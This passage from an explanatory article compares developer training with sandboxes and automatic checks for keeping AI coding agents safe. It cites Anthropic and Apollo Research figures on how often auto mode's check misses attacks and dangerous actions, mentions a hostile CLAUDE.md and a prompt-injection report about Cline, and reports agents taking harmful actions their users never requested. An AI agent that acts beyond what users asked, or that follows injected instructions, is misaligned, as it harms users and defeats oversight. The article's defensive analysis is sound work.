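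Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product.

Defaults can also improve the agent's code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), which covered 400 AI-written web applications, a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced reported security findings by about a third. The reduction was similar for both coding agents tested. An organisation can put such a paragraph in a shared template instead of teaching every developer to write one. The researchers warn that asking for security features also leads the agent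 to install more packages, which need their own checks.

Supporters of training can answer that people choose the defaults and can turn them off. Cline's maintainers gave a triage agent shell access and let strangers start it, and most Claude Code users have at some point told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. A sandbox that gets in the way will tempt developers to bypass it unless they understand what it protects. Glas and colleagues argue that technical solutions aren't enough by themselves because models are unpredictable and software is complex. SecureFlag sells training, but its *Producing Secure Code with AI Assistants* makes the fair point that scanning for flaws doesn't teach developers how to prevent them.

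Automatic checks also fail. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's check missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work with no attacker involved, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

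Recognising some warning signs takes knowledge that no general check includes. A colleague may know that the security team named in a hostile CLAUDE.md doesn't exist, and a maintainer could have recognised that Khan's report about Cline was urgent. These are good arguments for training, but they concern occasional decisions that people have time to think about, not permission prompts that developers answer dozens of times in an afternoon.

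The choice between training and technical limits therefore seems to depend more on how often a decision comes up than on a general preference for relying on people or software. For decisions that developers face dozens of times a day, the evidence favours limits that don't depend on their attention. Training is more likely to help with decisions that they make rarely and that stay in force, such as which secrets to give a workflow. A team with one free afternoon would probably gain more from helping each developer set up a sandbox and remove production keys than from a lecture on suspicious text. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and an exercise like the one above could prove it wrong.

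### Whether the law requires training

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". The measures must suit what the staff know and how they use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures, so employers should check which wording is in force. Neither version mentions coding agents or prompt injection, or requires a particular course.

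Elsewhere, official advice can have much the same effect as a law. Ho and colleagues note that organisations often provide security training to satisfy regulations or insurers, and that the US health department recommends annual courses and monthly phishing simulations for larger healthcare organisations. An employer can easily show an inspector how many people have completed a course. At UC San Diego Health, about 84% of employees were up to date with their training in an average month, but those who were overdue clicked on phishing links no more often than those who had just finished the course.
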